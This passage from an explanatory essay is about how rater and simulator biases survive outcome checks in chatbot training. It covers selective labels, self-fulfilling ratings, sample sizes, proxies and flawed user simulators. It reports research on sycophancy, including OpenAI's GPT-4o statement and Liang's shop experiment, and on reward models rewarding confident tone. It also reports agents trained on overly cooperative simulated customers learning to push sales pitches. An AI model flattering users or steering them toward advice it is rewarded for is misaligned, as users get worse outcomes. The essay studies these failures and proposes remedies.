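The developers see that 70% of the approved plans work, which seems reassuring. But these raters dislike cautious plans, which led them to reject many good ones, and 80% of the rejected plans would have worked. The raters were right about only 500 of the 1,000 plans (the 420 approved plans that worked and the 80 rejected plans that would have failed), which is no better than chance.

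The developers can only work out a range for the raters' accuracy from the approved plans alone. The raters were right 82% of the time if every rejected plan would have failed, and 42% if every one would have worked. Following the approved runners for longer won't narrow this range. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, applies the same reasoning to loans, where nobody knows whether the applicants a loan officer turned down would have repaid.

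A common statistical correction gives extra weight to approved items that resemble the rejected ones. It fails if the raters reject every item of a certain kind, because no similar approved items exist to be weighted. It can also fail if the raters relied on something that nobody recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this second problem.

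De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcomes. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, and there is reason to think this consistency comes from expertise, a model can learn from their verdict as if it were the outcome. This treats consensus as ground truth in the cases that nobody can check. In the example, it would record all 400 rejected plans as failures, although 320 would have worked. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognize this danger. When it isn't clear that the experts' agreement is correct, they propose using the method only to test whether a model is reliable.

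The most direct remedy is to approve some rejected items at random. If the developers gave 100 of the 400 rejected plans to runners, about 80 would work, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. That would be enough to show that the raters weren't weeding out the worse plans. A physiotherapist would first have to confirm that none of the plans was likely to cause serious harm. Nobody should use this remedy for answers that might help someone commit suicide.

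Where random approval is too risky, developers can still compare two ways of rating. D'Amour explains a result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that makes this possible. Suppose developers randomly divide 2,000 plans between raters who use an old guideline and raters who use a new one:

| | Approved | Approved and worked | Approved and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guideline | 600 | 420 | 180 |
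| New guideline | 700 | 510 | 190 |

Because the division was random, each group contained about the same number of workable plans. So raters with the new guideline rejected about 90 fewer workable plans and approved about 10 more unworkable ones. The developers can decide whether that is an improvement without knowing how many workable plans the raters rejected in total.

### Funding the favorites

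Ratings can also cause the results that seem to confirm them. Suppose reviewers judge 200 equally promising research proposals, and the 100 they prefer get funding. Half of the funded projects succeed, but only a fifth of the unfunded ones do, because the researchers have to work on them in their spare time. The reviewers seem to have been right about 65% of the proposals (50 successes and 80 failures), even though choosing at random would have worked just as well. An app that labels a knee plan "top rated" might have a similar effect if the label makes runners follow the plan more closely.

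A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if it prevents the harm it predicted. This could have undermined the study of hospital software, because the hospital used the risk scores to decide who got extra care. If that care had quickly improved the health of the highest-scoring patients, accurate scores could have looked too high. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore ran several checks to rule out a large effect from the extra care before they used patients' health to judge the scores.

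To find out whether reviewers can recognize good proposals, a funder could give money to some proposals chosen at random. Among the funded projects in the example, highly rated and poorly rated proposals would succeed equally often, so the reviewers' apparent skill would disappear. A cheaper remedy is to hide the ratings from anyone who could influence the result. The comparison of two guidelines also needs this precaution, because it assumes that a plan works equally well whichever guideline led to its approval.

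### How many runners does it take?

Some outcomes depend on so many things that one result shows very little. A runner's knee may heal because of the plan, a new pair of shoes or a quiet month at work. Researchers deal with this by giving each plan to many randomly chosen runners. A common rule of thumb for the number they need is:

runners per plan = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average success rate of the two plans and d is the difference between their rates. This many runners gives the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

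| Success rates of the two plans | Runners needed for each plan |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | about 85 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,500 |
| 60% and 62% | about 9,500 |
| 60% and 61% | about 38,000 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runners, because d is squared. Rare outcomes require even larger samples. If AI support lowers the rate of interval cancers by 12%, as the Swedish screening trial suggested, a trial would need about 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. The Swedish trial had about 53,000 in each group.

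A large sample doesn't make up for a lack of random assignment. If raters tend to choose encouraging plans for younger, fitter runners, those plans will seem to work better no matter how many runners the developers follow.

Developers may also have replaced a model by the time its results arrive, which makes quick feedback tempting. In its first statement on the GPT-4o episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

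Developers can compromise by using an early sign of the later result, such as how much the knee hurts after two weeks. But this sign is a proxy, like the hospital's costs. If the encouraging plan relieves pain at first and causes injuries in the third month, developers who rely on the early sign will favor the wrong plan. They therefore have to follow some runners for the full period to check whether the early sign predicts the result, and repeat this check when the advice changes.

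### Checked programs and unchecked poems

Suppose an audit shows that raters add 1.5 points for a confident tone. The developers correct the reward for programs and factual questions, where they can check the answers. They can't check comments on a user's poem against outcomes, so the reward model may still add the bonus there. A second audit of programs and factual questions would find nothing wrong.

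Developers might hope that training on checkable tasks teaches general habits, such as careful reasoning, that improve other answers too. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives mixed evidence on this. Researchers trained a model in four ways, two with answers they could verify and two with a reward model. All four reduced its reasoning errors on a mathematics test, from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%. A version trained without reference answers did about as well as the one trained on verified mathematics.

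But the four versions differed widely on open-ended requests. On one benchmark, their scores ranged from 29.9 to 61.2. On another, which adjusts for length and formatting, the version trained on chat requests with a reward model scored 77.0, while the one trained on verified mathematics scored 62.8. So better reasoning on checkable problems didn't by itself produce the best answers to open-ended ones. However, AI judges grade both benchmarks, and they may favor some of the same kinds of answers as the reward model.

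A check on results can also miss much of what matters within a single task. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers who wanted an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. An automatic check gave the agent credit if the company's database ended up in the right state. These scores had little relation to how good people thought the service was.

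Liang and colleagues found some transfer from one subject to others. They trained a small model on hindsight feedback in their simulated shop, then tested it on unrelated questions about facts and privacy:

| | Original model | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on tests for made-up facts | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| Answers that shifted with the user's stated preference | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
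| Refusals to reveal private information | 62% | 58% | 71% |

The model seems to have learned something more general than honesty about televisions, although its sycophancy hardly changed. All of these tests have known answers, so they don't show what happened to its comments on poems.

Neither experiment shows whether a bias that raters share becomes weaker on questions without outcomes. Developers could partly test this by withholding the outcomes of some checkable questions. For example, they could correct the reward using only the results of running programs, then measure the confidence bonus on medical questions with known answers. If the bonus remains there, it probably remains for poems too.

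### When the simulator shares the mistake

A simulator can predict outcomes even for plans that nobody has tried. It will often be wrong, but as Liang and colleagues argue, a chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user as long as the simulator's errors are independent of the conversation.

This argument deals with deception, but not with bad advice that the simulator already favors. Suppose the simulator shares the raters' excessive faith in encouraging plans:

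| | Real chance of success | Simulated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 70% | 60% |
| Encouraging plan | 50% | 75% |

Training will reward the chatbot for recommending the encouraging plan. Its advice will leave more runners with sore knees even if it doesn't exaggerate anything. Liang and colleagues' proofs don't rule this out, because they limit the error from watching the consequences for too short a time, not the error from simulating the wrong consequences.

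The simulator's errors can also depend on the chatbot's answers, because a simulation of advice usually has to include the person who receives it, and that simulated user reads the conversation. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared simulated users with real ones, using conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The main comparison covered 374 conversations with customers, some of whom later paid. At up to three points in each conversation, an AI model playing the customer wrote the next message. A second model then classified that message and the one the real customer had sent.

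Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers seemed to be considering the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn to make sales pitches more often than real customers' responses justify. The simulator's error depends on what the agent says, so the argument from independence doesn't apply.

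Chen puts more emphasis on the gap between customers who later bought and those who didn't. On a scale from 0 to 4, the simulator overstated interest by 0.40 points for customers who didn't buy, but by only 0.09 for those who did. Some gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because it has no information about which customers will eventually pay. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its average error fell to about a fifth of its earlier size, while the gap hardly changed. That fits the idea that much of the gap comes from missing information. It doesn't explain why the original simulator overstated interest in both groups, or why it responded so favorably to sales pitches.

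Zhou and colleagues found similar problems when they compared 31 simulators with their 451 participants. The simulated users were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated users tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. GPT-5.1 rated the service 18% of the scale higher than people did. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. The participants were acting out assigned tasks, so the gap might be larger with customers who had really missed a flight.

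The errors don't always go in the same direction, so developers can't correct them by subtracting a constant. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users made AI agents look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

Developers can audit a simulator by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, but they have to do this separately for each kind of advice. In the example, the simulator underrates cautious plans by 10 points and overrates encouraging ones by 25. By the rule of thumb above, about 100 runners on each plan would probably be enough to show that the simulator had ranked the plans in the wrong order.

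The routes by which shared errors survive outcome checks call for different precautions:

| How the error survives | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is another opinion | Approval is high, but nobody has measured accuracy | Measure something that pleasing people can't improve |
| The test is wrong | Strong models keep failing the same tasks, or pass by guessing unstated details | Try the test on varied correct and faulty solutions, and review random passes and failures |
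| The outcome is a convenient proxy | Another reasonable outcome gives a different ranking | Compare several outcomes, including some closer to the real goal |
| Only approved items have outcomes | Nobody knows what would have happened to rejected items | Approve a random few where that is safe, or compare two rating methods at random |
| The rating influences the result | Highly rated items also get more support | Give support at random, or hide the ratings |
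| The outcome is late or has many causes | Luck could explain the difference | Assign items at random, use a large enough sample, and check early signs against later results |
| Only some questions have outcomes | The audit covers only programs and facts | Keep back the outcomes for one kind of question and see whether the correction carries over |
| The simulator shares the error | Simulated users rarely object or leave | Compare the simulator with real outcomes for each kind of advice |
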